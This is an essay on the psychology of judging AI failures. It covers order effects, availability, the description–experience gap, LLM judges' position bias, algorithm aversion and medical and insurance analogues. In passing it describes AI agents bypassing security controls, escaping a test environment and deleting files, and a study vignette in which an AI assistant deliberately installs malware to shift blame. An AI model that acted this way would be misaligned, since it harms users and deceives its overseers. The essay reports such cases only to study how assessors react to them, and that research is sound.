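Psychologists have also asked whether people respond to the examples they recall or to how easy recalling them feels. In 1991 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to list either 6 or 12 occasions on which they had been assertive. Those who listed 12 had more evidence but rated themselves as less assertive, supposedly because finding 12 examples had felt difficult. If the same effect held in AI safety assessment, assessors asked to name 3 break-ins would be more alarmed than those asked to name 12.

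Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 582 results from 263 studies of this kind. They found a medium-sized effect, of which the feeling of ease accounted for a third to a half, and estimated that correcting for publication bias might reduce it by up to a third. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) reanalysed their data, giving larger studies more weight, and the effect almost disappeared. In a newer collection of published tests, 83% were statistically significant, but the estimated rate for all tests run, published or not, was about 8%. A replication of the 1991 experiment with 1,323 people also failed, as did one by Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer with 661. The feeling of ease is therefore a poor basis for predicting how assessors will react, and which failures they can remember probably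 matters more.

The familiar claim that people overestimate dramatic dangers because the news is full of them also needs correcting. It comes largely from a 1978 study in which Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked Americans how many people die each year from each of 41 causes. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed their data together with data from two later repetitions, in Germany and Switzerland. News coverage exaggerated dramatic causes such as homicide and tornadoes in all three countries, but people's estimates did so only in the original American data. Across all three datasets, the evidence favoured no such bias in people's estimates by about seven to one. The number of cases participants could recall among people they knew personally did predict their estimates. Pachur suggests that people may discount examples they know come from the media.

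The three samples were small, with between 45 and 85 people each, and the experiments measured estimates of frequency rather than how worried people were. Heavy coverage could still misdirect an assessor's attention without distorting their estimates. AI assessors also probably lack the same protection. Almost everyone knows somebody who has had heart disease, but few people know anyone whose company an AI agent has broken into, so an assessor of that kind of failure may have little except published reports to go on.

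### Updating one item at a time

Recency effects need a different explanation, because an assessor can remember every item on a short list and still give the last one too much weight. The most influential explanation is the belief-adjustment model, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in its full form in 1992. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, summarise its central idea: people take their current position as an anchor, then adjust it according to how strongly each new item confirms or contradicts it. When someone is judging whether a claim is true, the formula is

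new belief = current belief + weight × strength of the evidence

Belief runs from 0 to 1. The strength of the evidence runs from −1, for evidence strongly against the claim, to +1, for evidence strongly in favour. The weight depends on the current belief:

- for evidence against the claim, weight = α × current belief
- for evidence in favour, weight = β × (1 − current belief)

α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that describe how sensitive the person is to each kind of evidence. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call the result a contrast or surprise effect. The more firmly someone holds a belief, the more a contrary item reduces it and the less a supporting item adds.

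Suppose an assessor starts with a belief of 0.5 that a model is safe, and both sensitivities are 1. A clean audit has a strength of +0.6 and a break-in −0.6.

| Order | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|
| Clean audit, then break-in | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Break-in, then clean audit | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

The same two items leave the assessor fairly worried when the break-in comes second and fairly reassured when the audit does. The break-in lowers the assessor's belief more when it comes second because the audit has just raised that belief. Under Bayes' rule, with likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4, both orders would return the belief to 0.5.

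With full sensitivity, the gap between the two orders equals the product of the two strengths, here 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, whatever the starting belief. The gap is therefore largest when strong evidence points both ways. If both sensitivities were a half, it would shrink to 0.09. Two items that point the same way produce no gap. For example, break-ins with strengths of −0.6 and −0.3 reduce a belief of 0.5 to 0.14 in either order.

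The formula changes slightly when people estimate a quantity, such as a failure rate, rather than judge a claim. They compare each new item with their current estimate instead of with zero. A mildly bad result can look reassuring after a terrible one, so recency effects can appear even when all the evidence is bad.

Hogarth and Einhorn predicted recency for mixed evidence when people revise their judgement after each item. They predicted primacy, meaning more weight for earlier items, when people give a single judgement at the end and the items are few and simple. The first item then sets the anchor, and people make one adjustment for all the others together. When the items are complicated, people tend to work through them one at a time even if nobody asks for interim judgements, which again produces recency. In a long series, people respond less to each further item, which favours primacy.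 So an assessor who updates a risk register after every technical report may well show recency. Someone who skims three short summaries before writing a single verdict may give the first one too much weight.

*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested several of these predictions. The recency effect appeared when evidence was mixed and was larger when the items differed more in strength, as the formula implies. It persisted even after training to help people understand the task. In another experiment, on a military-style reasoning task, the effect faded and then disappeared as training continued, so practice may work better than explanation.

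Of the groups that have been studied well, auditors are probably the most similar to safety assessors. They gather evidence a piece at a time from an organisation that wants a favourable verdict, and other people rely on their opinion. *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005) calls the belief-adjustment model an integral part of accounting research on how people revise beliefs. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) explains that, under this model, the order of evidence should matter to auditors only when the evidence is mixed. Robert and Alison Ashton had already found this pattern among practising auditors in *Sequential Belief Revision in Auditing* (1988).

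Experience and the need to justify a judgement can both reduce recency effects. In *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability* (1993), Jane Kennedy compared auditors with business students and told some of each group that they would have to justify their judgements. The students showed recency only when they did not expect to justify themselves, while the auditors showed none in either condition. Cushing and Ahlawat, in *Mitigation of Recency Bias in Audit Judgment* (1996), found recency among auditors, but not among those who had to document their reasoning.

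These results conflict on whether auditors show recency effects without help, perhaps because their experience protects them only on tasks they know well. Few AI assessors have much experience of judging break-ins, so relying on expertise alone would be risky. Having assessors write down their reasons is easy and seems more promising. However, Kennedy's explanation is that accountability makes people try harder, and trying harder does not help assessors who lack a fact they need, such as the number of clean runs.

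### Rare events and narrow escapes

Other research finds that people give rare disasters too little weight rather than too much. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) offered 100 students choices between gambles. Half of the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half learned about the gambles by drawing outcomes from each one on a computer, as many times as they liked, and then made one choice that counted.

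In one choice, students could lose 3 points for certain or take a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32. Among those who read the probabilities, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled outcomes. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

Much of this neglect of the rare loss comes from small samples. The students typically drew about 15 times in total, seven or eight from each gamble, and someone who draws seven times from the risky gamble has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. Hertwig and colleagues also found that later draws predicted choices better than earlier ones. This recency effect led the students to neglect the rare loss, because their last few draws seldom included it. Later studies have found the effect inconsistently, and the gap between choices based on experience and choices based on description shrinks when people take larger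 samples.

An engineer who uses a coding agent every day is in the same position as the students who sampled. If the agent wipes a customer's files in one session out of 10,000, an engineer who has used it for 500 sessions has a 95% chance of never having seen it do so. A regulator who reads the failure rate in a table is in the position of the other students. The engineer and the regulator may disagree about the agent's safety even if both have read their evidence correctly.

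Even when something goes wrong, people may learn little from it if the outcome is good. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people to rate a fictional manager of an unmanned spacecraft project who had skipped safety checks under time pressure. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, a design flaw caused trouble after launch, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in a helpful position. In a third, the flaw destroyed the mission. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions, but people rated him about as highly after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission, and much lower when the mission was lost.

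Near misses can also make people more cautious. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin studied hurricanes in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) and distinguished disasters that did not happen from disasters that almost happened. People were less inclined to protect themselves when a house had come through earlier storms undamaged, but more inclined to do so when the story stressed how close the damage had come.

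A model that escapes its test environment but touches nothing outside could also be described accurately in two ways: "No outside system was affected" or "nothing stood between the model and outside systems." The experiments suggest that assessors who read the first description would become more complacent and those who read the second more cautious. The event also matters for what it reveals about the safeguards (its signal value), which is the same in both descriptions.

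### How one tendency can produce both neglect and overreaction

A single habit could produce both errors, even though the findings seem to conflict. Suppose a person keeps only 90% of their accumulated weight of evidence each time something new arrives. In Good's example of the loaded die, each six adds about 3 decibans in favour of loading and any other throw subtracts about 1. After a thousand throws without a six, the correct total is about 1,000 decibans against loading. The forgetful person's total never exceeds 10 decibans, or odds of 10 to 1, because by then they lose as much old evidence with each throw as they gain.

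A six on the next throw should hardly change the odds, but for the forgetful person they go from 10 to 1 to about 4 to 1. After another ten throws, only about 1 of the six's 3 decibans remains, and after forty, almost nothing. Because the person first overreacts to each six and then forgets it, they may never add up the evidence if the die really is loaded and sixes keep turning up at long intervals.

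People seem to behave somewhat like this. In two online studies, volunteers watched sequences of coloured beads and reported their beliefs about where the beads came from. They gave too much weight to recent beads and to beads that contradicted what they already believed, which fits a tendency to underuse earlier information.

The strength of the evidence also affects whether people overreact or underreact to it. In experiments where people know how reliable a signal is, they treat very weak signals as about twice as strong as they are, and they respond too little to signals that should move them from even odds to a probability of two-thirds or more. In the earlier example, the transcript from the wide search had a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which should move an assessor from even odds to about 55%, in the range where people overreact. The transcript that a user stumbled on had a ratio of 4,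 which should move the assessor to 80%, in the range where people underreact. Assessors might therefore treat the two transcripts as much more alike than they are.

Psychonomic Society's *Probability estimation* describes a theory that people leave an estimate unchanged for a while and then shift it abruptly after considering recent events. An assessor who leaves an estimate unchanged through four minor reports and doubles it after a fifth may seem to have panicked over the fifth, but the new estimate could be about right for all five together.

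A vivid experience can also limit what people prepare for. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study of people living on flood plains, who seemed to worry only about losses up to the size of those in their most recent floods. A developer that has dealt with one moderate break-in could likewise overestimate the chance of another like it and neglect the chance of a much larger one.

### Order effects in language models that judge evidence

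AI graders read many safety transcripts, so the order of the evidence may affect an assessment before any person sees it. Models acting as judges are often asked to choose the better of two answers. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 such judges on more than 150,000 comparisons, presenting the same pairs of answers in both orders. Many judges changed their verdict when the order was swapped, more often than chance variation would explain. Some favoured the first answer and others the last. The effect depended strongly on the difference in quality between the answers and was largest when they were close.

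Language models can also favor a passage because it has a recent date. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) attached invented publication dates to passages of text and asked seven models to rank the passages by relevance to a query. All seven moved passages with recent dates up the list, in one case by 95 places. When a model chose between two equally relevant passages, adding dates reversed its preference up to 25% of the time on average. The effect was smaller in larger models but did not disappear. A model that ranks incident reports for an assessor could likewise rank older failures lower, even if the system that failed has not changed.

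Evidence that arrives in stages can produce a primacy effect instead. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks that models could do well from complete instructions and revealed the instructions a piece at a time. Performance fell by 39% on average. The models often attempted a full answer too early, then relied on it too heavily when more information came. A model that reads a long agent transcript in sections might also settle on an innocent explanation near the start.

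*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which a model answered a question, received advice from another model, and then answered again. When the model could see its own first answer, it became more confident in that answer and less likely to change it. But it also gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice, and more than Bayes' rule would justify. This overweighting resembles the contrast effect in Hogarth and Einhorn's formula, although the cause may be different.

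The models in these experiments are several generations old, so the sizes of the effects may not apply to current judge models. But a developer can measure the effects directly by starting a fresh copy of the same model and showing it the same evidence in reverse order. This is impossible with a human auditor, who cannot forget the break-in report after reading it. If the model's verdict changes, the order had some influence on it. Averaging the verdicts from both orders would cancel a simple preference for the first or last item, but not an error that the model makes in both orders.

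## Studies of people who see or read about an AI failure

The experiments on word lists and gambles did not involve judging machines, and people may judge a machine's mistakes by a different standard from a person's. Psychologists and computer scientists have therefore shown volunteers an automated system failing, or a story about such a failure, and measured what they thought of the system afterwards. The best-known of these experiments used statistical formulas much simpler than today's AI.

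### Trust after a machine makes mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to play the part of a business school admissions officer and predict how well real students had done, using details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model predicted more accurately from the same data. Some participants first saw the results of 15 of the model's predictions, some saw the results of 15 of their own, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's next ten predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

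Participants who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Their confidence in it averaged about 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.1 among those who had not seen it perform. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower participants' confidence in themselves.

Dietvorst and colleagues also ran a version about airline passenger numbers, in which the model made about half as much error as the participants. Because some similar studies had given weaker results, they repeated it with 1,036 people and found the effect again, though it was smaller. Their test statistics imply a correlation between seeing the model's results alongside one's own and rejecting the model of about 0.38 in the business school experiment and 0.15 in the large replication.

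The business school model missed by about 23 percentiles on average, so anyone who had expected better was right to lose some confidence in it. The mistake was switching to a forecaster who missed by about 27. A company can make the same mistake if it withdraws an AI system after a publicised failure and returns to an older process whose failures nobody has counted.

Later work suggests that people don't distrust algorithms from the start. In six experiments, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people followed advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This fits the earlier results, in which participants who had not seen the statistical model perform were also more confident in it than in the human forecaster. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reviews several studies in which people's reliance fell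 further after bad advice from an algorithm than after bad advice from a person, except when the algorithm could learn. An overview on the website The Living Library lists this harsher reaction to algorithmic error as one of five causes of algorithm aversion; another is a desire for agency. People may therefore avoid an AI system for reasons other than its failures.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a generative tool that turns written prompts into diagrams. The researchers showed 577 American adults the tool's attempts at ten tasks, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

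A participant who cared only about average winnings, and assumed the tool would keep failing at the rate they had seen, would bid 45 cents after one error, 35 after three and 25 after five. Actual bids fell by 6 cents between one error and five, rather than 20, so people seem to have responded too little to the difference in failure rates. But they had to write their own prompts for the paid tasks, and their bids may partly reflect how well they expected to do that. Every participant saw at least one error, so the experiment also can't show how much the first error reduced trust. The low bids after a single error could mean that it reduced trust a lot, or just that people were careful with their money.

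The timing of the errors varied too. Some participants saw the tasks roughly from easiest to hardest and others in the reverse order, so errors on the hard tasks could come late or early. Anthis and colleagues published their data but did not compare early and late errors, so it is unclear which reduced trust more. The belief-adjustment model would predict a recency effect, because participants guessed and then saw the result of each task in turn. However, they also saw a summary of the results, including the error rate, before they bid, which may have removed much of any order effect. Putting the same kind of summary at the top of an incident report would take assessors very little effort.

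Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy tasks to do more damage than errors on hard ones, but the difference in bids was small (23 cents against 25) and not statistically significant. The expected difference did appear among people who saw five errors and who rarely read or watch anything about AI. Raphaël Raux and Bnaya Dreyfuss found a clearer effect in laboratory experiments, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024). Their participants concluded too much from AI failures on tasks that humans find easy. A person who cannot count the letters in a word probably can't do harder things either, but this doesn't follow for an AI system. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people made a related error, expecting an AI agent's abilities to rise and fall together even after seeing evidence that they did not.

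### Holding one system's failure against another

People also generalise from one AI system to others. Longoni and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments with 3,724 people. In one, 205 participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly home care had been cut from 56 hours to 32. Half read that an algorithm had recalculated her hours, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm (or a person) doing the same work for Kentucky was to make mistakes. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. Longoni and colleagues call this effect *algorithmic transference*. Across their studies, the difference ranged from about a third of a standard deviation to a full standard deviation.

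Longoni and colleagues argue that people see algorithms as more similar to each other than humans are. In another experiment, participants rated algorithms as more similar, and these ratings statistically accounted for most of the effect. But participants gave the ratings after predicting the next failure, so some may have been justifying their predictions. In a stronger test, the researchers told some participants that different states used different contractors and that the states' algorithms had very little in common. Among these participants, the difference between algorithms and people disappeared. This information came close to telling participants the answer, but the result shows that they use information about similarity when they have it.

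Everyone in these experiments read about a failure, so it is hard to separate the story's effect on their estimates from the error they already expected from algorithms. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) included a comparison group that did not read about a failure. Participants read about an assistant, either an AI or a human, at an office with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software in order to blame the damage for late work. In the other, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and did the job.

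In the first of two experiments, with 720 people, an assistant's bad behaviour led participants to expect more immoral behaviour from other assistants of the same kind, whether human or AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, their expectation that chatbot assistants in general would act immorally was 3.93 after the bad behaviour and 2.74 after the ordinary behaviour. For human assistants, the figures were 3.49 and 2.67. The effect was somewhat larger for chatbots, but the difference between the two effects could have been due to chance.

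The second experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked about all AIs and all humans instead of only assistants. One AI's bad behaviour raised the rating of AIs in general from 2.51 to 3.61, or about 0.8 standard deviations. One human's bad behaviour barely changed the rating of humans in general (4.15 compared with 4.05). Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard.

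The name is a little misleading, because even after reading about Ezal the AI, participants expected less immorality from AIs than from humans. They changed their minds more about AIs than about humans, but people should learn more from one new case when they know little about the group. Most adults have met thousands of people, so they learn very little about humanity from one more bad colleague. The experiment therefore shows that one AI's behaviour changes what people think of AIs as a whole, but not whether the change is too large.

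### When the generalisation is justified

How far a failure should count against another system depends on the chance that the two share its cause. Suppose an assessor thinks that one agent in ten has a tendency to attack systems it should leave alone, and then learns that a particular agent has it. Another company sells an agent built on the same language model. If there is a 60% chance that the tendency comes from that shared model, and the other agent would then have it too, the probability for the other agent is

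0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64

An agent with a different underlying model might have only a 5% chance of sharing the cause, perhaps through similar training methods. The same calculation then gives about 15%, barely above the starting figure. A failure in one agent therefore justifies a large change in the estimate for a closely related agent, but only a small change for an agent with a different model.

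Longoni and colleagues consider the transfer they measured excessive because government agencies either build their own systems or buy them from various contractors. This argument is reasonable for benefit calculators but weaker for products that run on the same language model, or for successive models from one developer. But a common brand name is weak evidence that two products share a fault if the developer has changed the part that failed.

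People can also transfer too little from one system's failure to another. Another of Longoni and colleagues' experiments described an algorithm that had miscalculated disability benefits in Michigan, and asked about an algorithm in Ohio. Participants rated the chance of an error at 5.39 when Ohio's algorithm made the final decision and at 4.30 when it only assisted a person who made the decision. The second rating was no higher than the rating for a human working alone. A human reviewer might catch the errors, but the description gave no information about how often the reviewer would check the calculation or notice an error. An assessor should ask for evidence of this before accepting human oversight as a reason to ignore another system's failure.

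### Failures that users have lived through

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) compared reading about an AI failure with experiencing one, among people who often delegate tasks to AI agents. Starting from 163,487 Reddit posts, they identified 23 kinds of failure, including ignoring instructions, running on without making progress, and bypassing a security control to get a task done. They turned real accounts into short scenarios with the help of a language model. In July and August 2026, 73 experienced users then each judged five kinds of failure, giving 365 evaluations.

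For each kind of failure, participants read a description and a scenario, then said whether they had experienced such a failure themselves. They said they had in 187 evaluations, that they had not but thought it plausible in 114, and that they thought it implausible in 64. They also rated, on five-point scales, how serious the failure was, how easy it would be to notice, and how willing they would be to delegate afterwards. The table gives the estimated differences from people who had experienced the failure.

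| | Severity | Ease of noticing | Willingness to delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not experienced, but plausible | +0.60 | −0.48 | −0.87 |
| Not experienced, and implausible | +0.84 | −0.34 (not significant) | −0.98 |

People who had experienced a failure rated it less serious than those who had only read about it, and were more willing to keep delegating. Mittal and colleagues compare this to the description–experience gap. The comparison is loose, since the ratings measure how bad a failure would be, not how likely it is.

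Nobody assigned the experiences at random, so several causes are possible. Users may get used to failures, or those who have dealt with one may have learned how to limit the damage. Participants' suggestions for avoiding each failure partly fit the second explanation. Those with experience more often proposed practical steps such as changing the agent's instructions or checking its work, while the others tended to suggest restricting its permissions.

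Selection could produce the same pattern without anyone changing their mind. The study recruited frequent users, which excluded anyone who had given up on agents after one destroyed their files. Mittal and colleagues' analysis allowed for differences between people and between kinds of failure, so the pattern can't be explained simply by the common kinds being mild. But the leak or deletion a participant remembered may still have been milder than the one in the scenario. A cleaner test would randomly assign users either to work with an agent that fails in a harmless practice environment or to read an account of the same failure.

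It is also unclear which group judged severity better. Experienced users know more about what usually happens, but if they have mostly been lucky, they may underestimate how bad a failure could be, as people did after the near misses in the spacecraft experiment. Their ratings were sometimes oddly low even given the actual consequences. One participant threw away all of an agent's changes and redid the work by hand, but rated the failure only slightly serious.

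The study also contains evidence about availability. Before showing participants any scenarios, Mittal and colleagues asked them to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the relevant sort, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 kinds. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later judged that failure had experienced it. Across the 23 kinds, how often people recognised a failure from a description had almost no correlation with how often they recalled it (−0.06) or how often it appeared on Reddit (0.03). These correlations are rough because only 14 to 17 people judged each kind. Even so, an assessor who asks users what has gone wrong recently will probably get a misleading picture, and showing them a list of possible failures would work better.

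Participants tended to expect more serious kinds of failure to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing. Only 5 of 17 people reported experiencing an agent bypassing a security control, which had the highest severity rating, and only 1 of 14 reported an agent exposing private information. Some of the others may have experienced these failures without noticing them.

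### Which failures people notice, and what they want done

A larger survey found a similar gap in awareness among the general public. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot, based on publicly reported incidents and covering 12 kinds of failure. In the United States, 960 people each responded to one scenario assigned at random. Participants were widely aware of failures that show in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of failures that began earlier, such as a developer collecting or using data improperly.

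How salient a failure is to the public therefore depends partly on where it becomes visible. Users can see an invented legal case on the screen, but they may never see the decision to train on poor data, even if it causes many of the bad answers. Assessors who rely on public complaints will hear a lot about the answers and much less about their causes.

Li and colleagues also asked eight experts in responsible AI to identify the failure in each scenario. Based on the answers, Li and colleagues reclassified two of the 24 scenarios and accepted more than one plausible kind of failure for four others. If experts can disagree with the writers of a short account about what went wrong, assessors who read the same news story may take it as evidence of different problems.

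The survey had no comparison group that read about a chatbot working properly, so it can't show how much an incident changes people's estimates of risk. It also doesn't show whether incidents make people want stricter rules. There is some causal evidence that incidents can damage an institution's reputation. In a survey experiment with 1,460 American adults, some failures of government AI, such as unfairness, lowered people's opinion of the government. Longoni and colleagues likewise found that people were less inclined to apply for a benefit after reading about an algorithm's errors than after reading about a person's.

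The evidence on regulation is weaker. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative American survey from 2023 and found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development or banning some systems. But the survey did not show anyone an incident, and people who already favour regulation may describe AI as riskier for that reason. To test whether reading about a break-in increases support for a ban, an experimenter would have to give some people a report of the break-in and others a report of something else, then ask both groups about risk and regulation.

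### Users and assessors

Nearly all the people in these studies were lay users, students or members of online survey panels. Some had relevant skills, including Mittal and colleagues' participants, nearly half of whom worked in software engineering and about a third in research. But they judged agents as customers, who can reasonably consider only whether an agent is worth using, while a safety assessor also has to consider harm to people who never chose to use it.

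Technical knowledge alone may not help much. For one experiment, Longoni and colleagues recruited 202 people who had trained or worked in computing or high technology, and they generalized one algorithm's failure to another about as much as the general public did (0.34 standard deviations). In another experiment, scores on a 16-question test about AI made no difference to the effect. But all of these participants had only a short article to base their judgments on. Professional assessors can often find out which model a product uses, read the logs and ask how many runs went well, and they may have to defend their conclusion to colleagues. Researchers could test assessors by describing an incident involving one AI system and asking them to estimate the failure rate of another, varying whether the two systems share an underlying model. Good assessors should change their estimate much more when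 the systems share a model.

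## Decisions and opinions before and after a striking event

Doctors, homeowners and regulators usually have more at stake in their decisions than volunteers in experiments do, and they leave records of what they decided and when. Researchers can use these records to compare a person's decisions just before and just after a striking event. The comparison is most useful when the event gives almost no information relevant to the next decision. For example, a blood clot in one patient hardly changes the chance that the next patient, a stranger, also has one. If the doctor's decisions shift anyway, the event probably caused the shift.

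Comparing each doctor's decisions before and after the event cancels out differences between cautious and bold doctors. Other things, such as a hospital guideline, can still change on the same day, so researchers often check a second decision that the event should not affect. If a doctor also orders more hand X-rays after seeing the clot, the likely cause is a change in the doctor's patients or workload.

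### Testing for blood clots after a recent diagnosis

A pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, can be fatal. Its symptoms include shortness of breath, which has many causes that are more common, so emergency doctors have to decide whom to test. *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department* (Ly, 2021) studied 7,370 doctors at 104 American veterans' hospitals, using records of 416,720 visits for shortness of breath.

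The doctors tested 9.0% of these patients for embolism on average. In the ten days after a doctor diagnosed an embolism, that doctor's testing rate was 1.38 percentage points higher than in the ten days before (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 2.34), or about one extra test for every 72 patients. Ly found no significant change in thyroid tests or hand X-rays after an embolism diagnosis, or in embolism testing after a doctor diagnosed a collapsed lung. The patients' recorded risk factors did not change significantly either.

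Ly found no significant increase in any later ten-day period up to day 60 and concluded that the effect does not persist, but the evidence that it ended so soon is weak. As Ly acknowledges, the confidence interval for every later period includes 1.38 points, the increase in the first ten days. Testing was also 0.87 points higher on average over the full 60 days after the diagnosis than over the 60 days before. If it had returned to normal after ten days, the average increase would have been only about 0.23 points, a sixth of 1.38. The two comparisons use different baselines, so they need not agree exactly, but the effect may well have lasted for weeks.

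The study can't show whether the extra tests were excessive or made up for too little testing before. Comparing how often tests found a clot before and after the diagnosis would not help, because the period before it contains no diagnosed clots by definition.

### Prescribing after a patient is harmed

Warfarin reduces the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat, but it can cause serious bleeding. *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues, 2006) studied doctors in Ontario whose patient was admitted to hospital with a major bleed while taking warfarin. For each doctor, it compared the last other patient they treated before the bleed with the first they treated in each of several periods afterwards. It did the same for doctors whose patient had a stroke while not taking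 warfarin. The table shows the change in the odds that the later patient received warfarin.

| Days after the event | After a bleed on warfarin | After a stroke without warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| 0–90 | −21% | −5% |
| 91–180 | −40% | +5% |
| 181–270 | −39% | +22% |
| 271–360 | −28% | +23% |

The 40% fall in odds corresponds to a drop of about 12 percentage points from a prescribing rate of 48%. Prescriptions for ACE inhibitors, another type of heart drug, did not change significantly, so the doctors had not become reluctant to prescribe in general. The effect was larger after the first three months. This could be chance, but some doctors may also have learned about the bleed late, since the researchers had to infer from billing records which doctor was responsible for each patient.

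None of the changes after a stroke was statistically significant. Choudhry and colleagues suggest that doctors regret harm from a drug they prescribed more than harm from failing to prescribe one. But the study included only enough strokes to detect an increase in odds of about 30% or more, so it could have missed a smaller response.

The study did not measure the later patients' outcomes, but more than 90% of them were at high risk of stroke, and earlier research had found that only 30% to 60% of suitable patients received warfarin. The shift probably moved doctors further from good practice. People who approve AI models could show the same asymmetry, because a break-in by a model they released is easy to trace to them, while few people would notice the benefits lost by withholding a safe one.

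### Switching delivery method after a complication

Obstetricians often choose between a vaginal and a caesarean delivery under pressure. The economist Manasvini Singh studied 86,345 deliveries by 231 doctors at two American hospitals over 21 years. According to UMass Amherst, Singh's university, doctors whose previous delivery was a caesarean with complications were 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points more likely to deliver the next baby vaginally, depending on the statistical model. After a vaginal delivery with complications, they were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more likely to switch to a caesarean.

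Li and Colby (2021), in *Physicians' flawed heuristics in the delivery room*, point out that only the last delivery mattered, and the effect disappeared when the two deliveries were more than 72 hours apart. They also note that more experienced doctors switched more often. Experience seemed to protect auditors in Kennedy's experiment, but it may not protect professionals in every kind of work.

Of these medical studies, only Singh's reports harm to later patients. In The Conversation's *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions*, Singh writes that the next mother or baby was more likely to die when a doctor switched after a complication than when a doctor switched without one. Li and Colby describe the harm to patients as small. Singh's comparison is better than comparing patients whose doctors switched with those whose doctors did not, because a switch often means that a delivery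 is already going badly. But doctors who switch without a recent complication may have different medical reasons for switching, so the habit may not explain all of the difference in deaths.

Singh also estimates that the habit leads to about 23 potentially inappropriate caesareans and 50 potentially inappropriate vaginal deliveries per hospital each year. These estimates look too high. The two hospitals averaged about 2,060 deliveries a year each, so the estimates amount to roughly 1.1% and 2.4% of deliveries. Singh therefore seems to have applied the largest estimated effects to every delivery, although most don't follow a relevant complication.

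More severe events may have longer effects. *Adverse perinatal events and subsequent cesarean rate* (1999) covers 12 obstetricians and six deliveries that ended in a baby's death or lasting nerve injury. The caesarean rate of the doctors involved rose from 21.0% in the 50 deliveries before each event to 28.7% in the 50 after it, while the rate of similar doctors without such an event stayed at about 19%. The rise amounts to about 23 extra caesareans in 300 deliveries and follows only six events, so its size is very uncertain.

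### Flood insurance and forgotten floods

*Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) combined 18 years of data on US flood insurance policies with records of large floods in nearly every part of the country. After a flood, the number of policies per person in the affected community rose to about 9% above its usual level, then declined steadily. After nine years, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero.

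Prices do not explain the rise, because the government sets premiums for broad flood zones and does not raise them for a home that has flooded. Homeowners also did not seem to be learning how expensive floods are, since the rise was about the same after inexpensive floods as after expensive ones.

A large response to a flood could be sensible, so Gallagher tested whether the changes in insurance fit the beliefs of someone who used the whole flood record since 1958, and found that they did not. For example, two towns might each have had five flood years in the past 50, with residents who began by treating every possible yearly flood risk as equally likely. If only one town floods the following year, its residents should put their yearly risk at 13.2%, compared with 11.3% in the other town. After nine more years without a flood in either town, the estimates should be 11.3% and 9.7%. Most of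 the gap in estimated risk should therefore remain after nine years, but the gap in insurance had disappeared by then.

Forgetting is a better explanation. Suppose the residents of both towns remember only the last ten years, which included one earlier flood. After the new flood, their estimates are 25% in the flooded town and 17% in the other. This gap is more than four times as large as the one based on the full record, and it disappears once the new flood is more than ten years old. The gap would shrink gradually if people forgot at different times.

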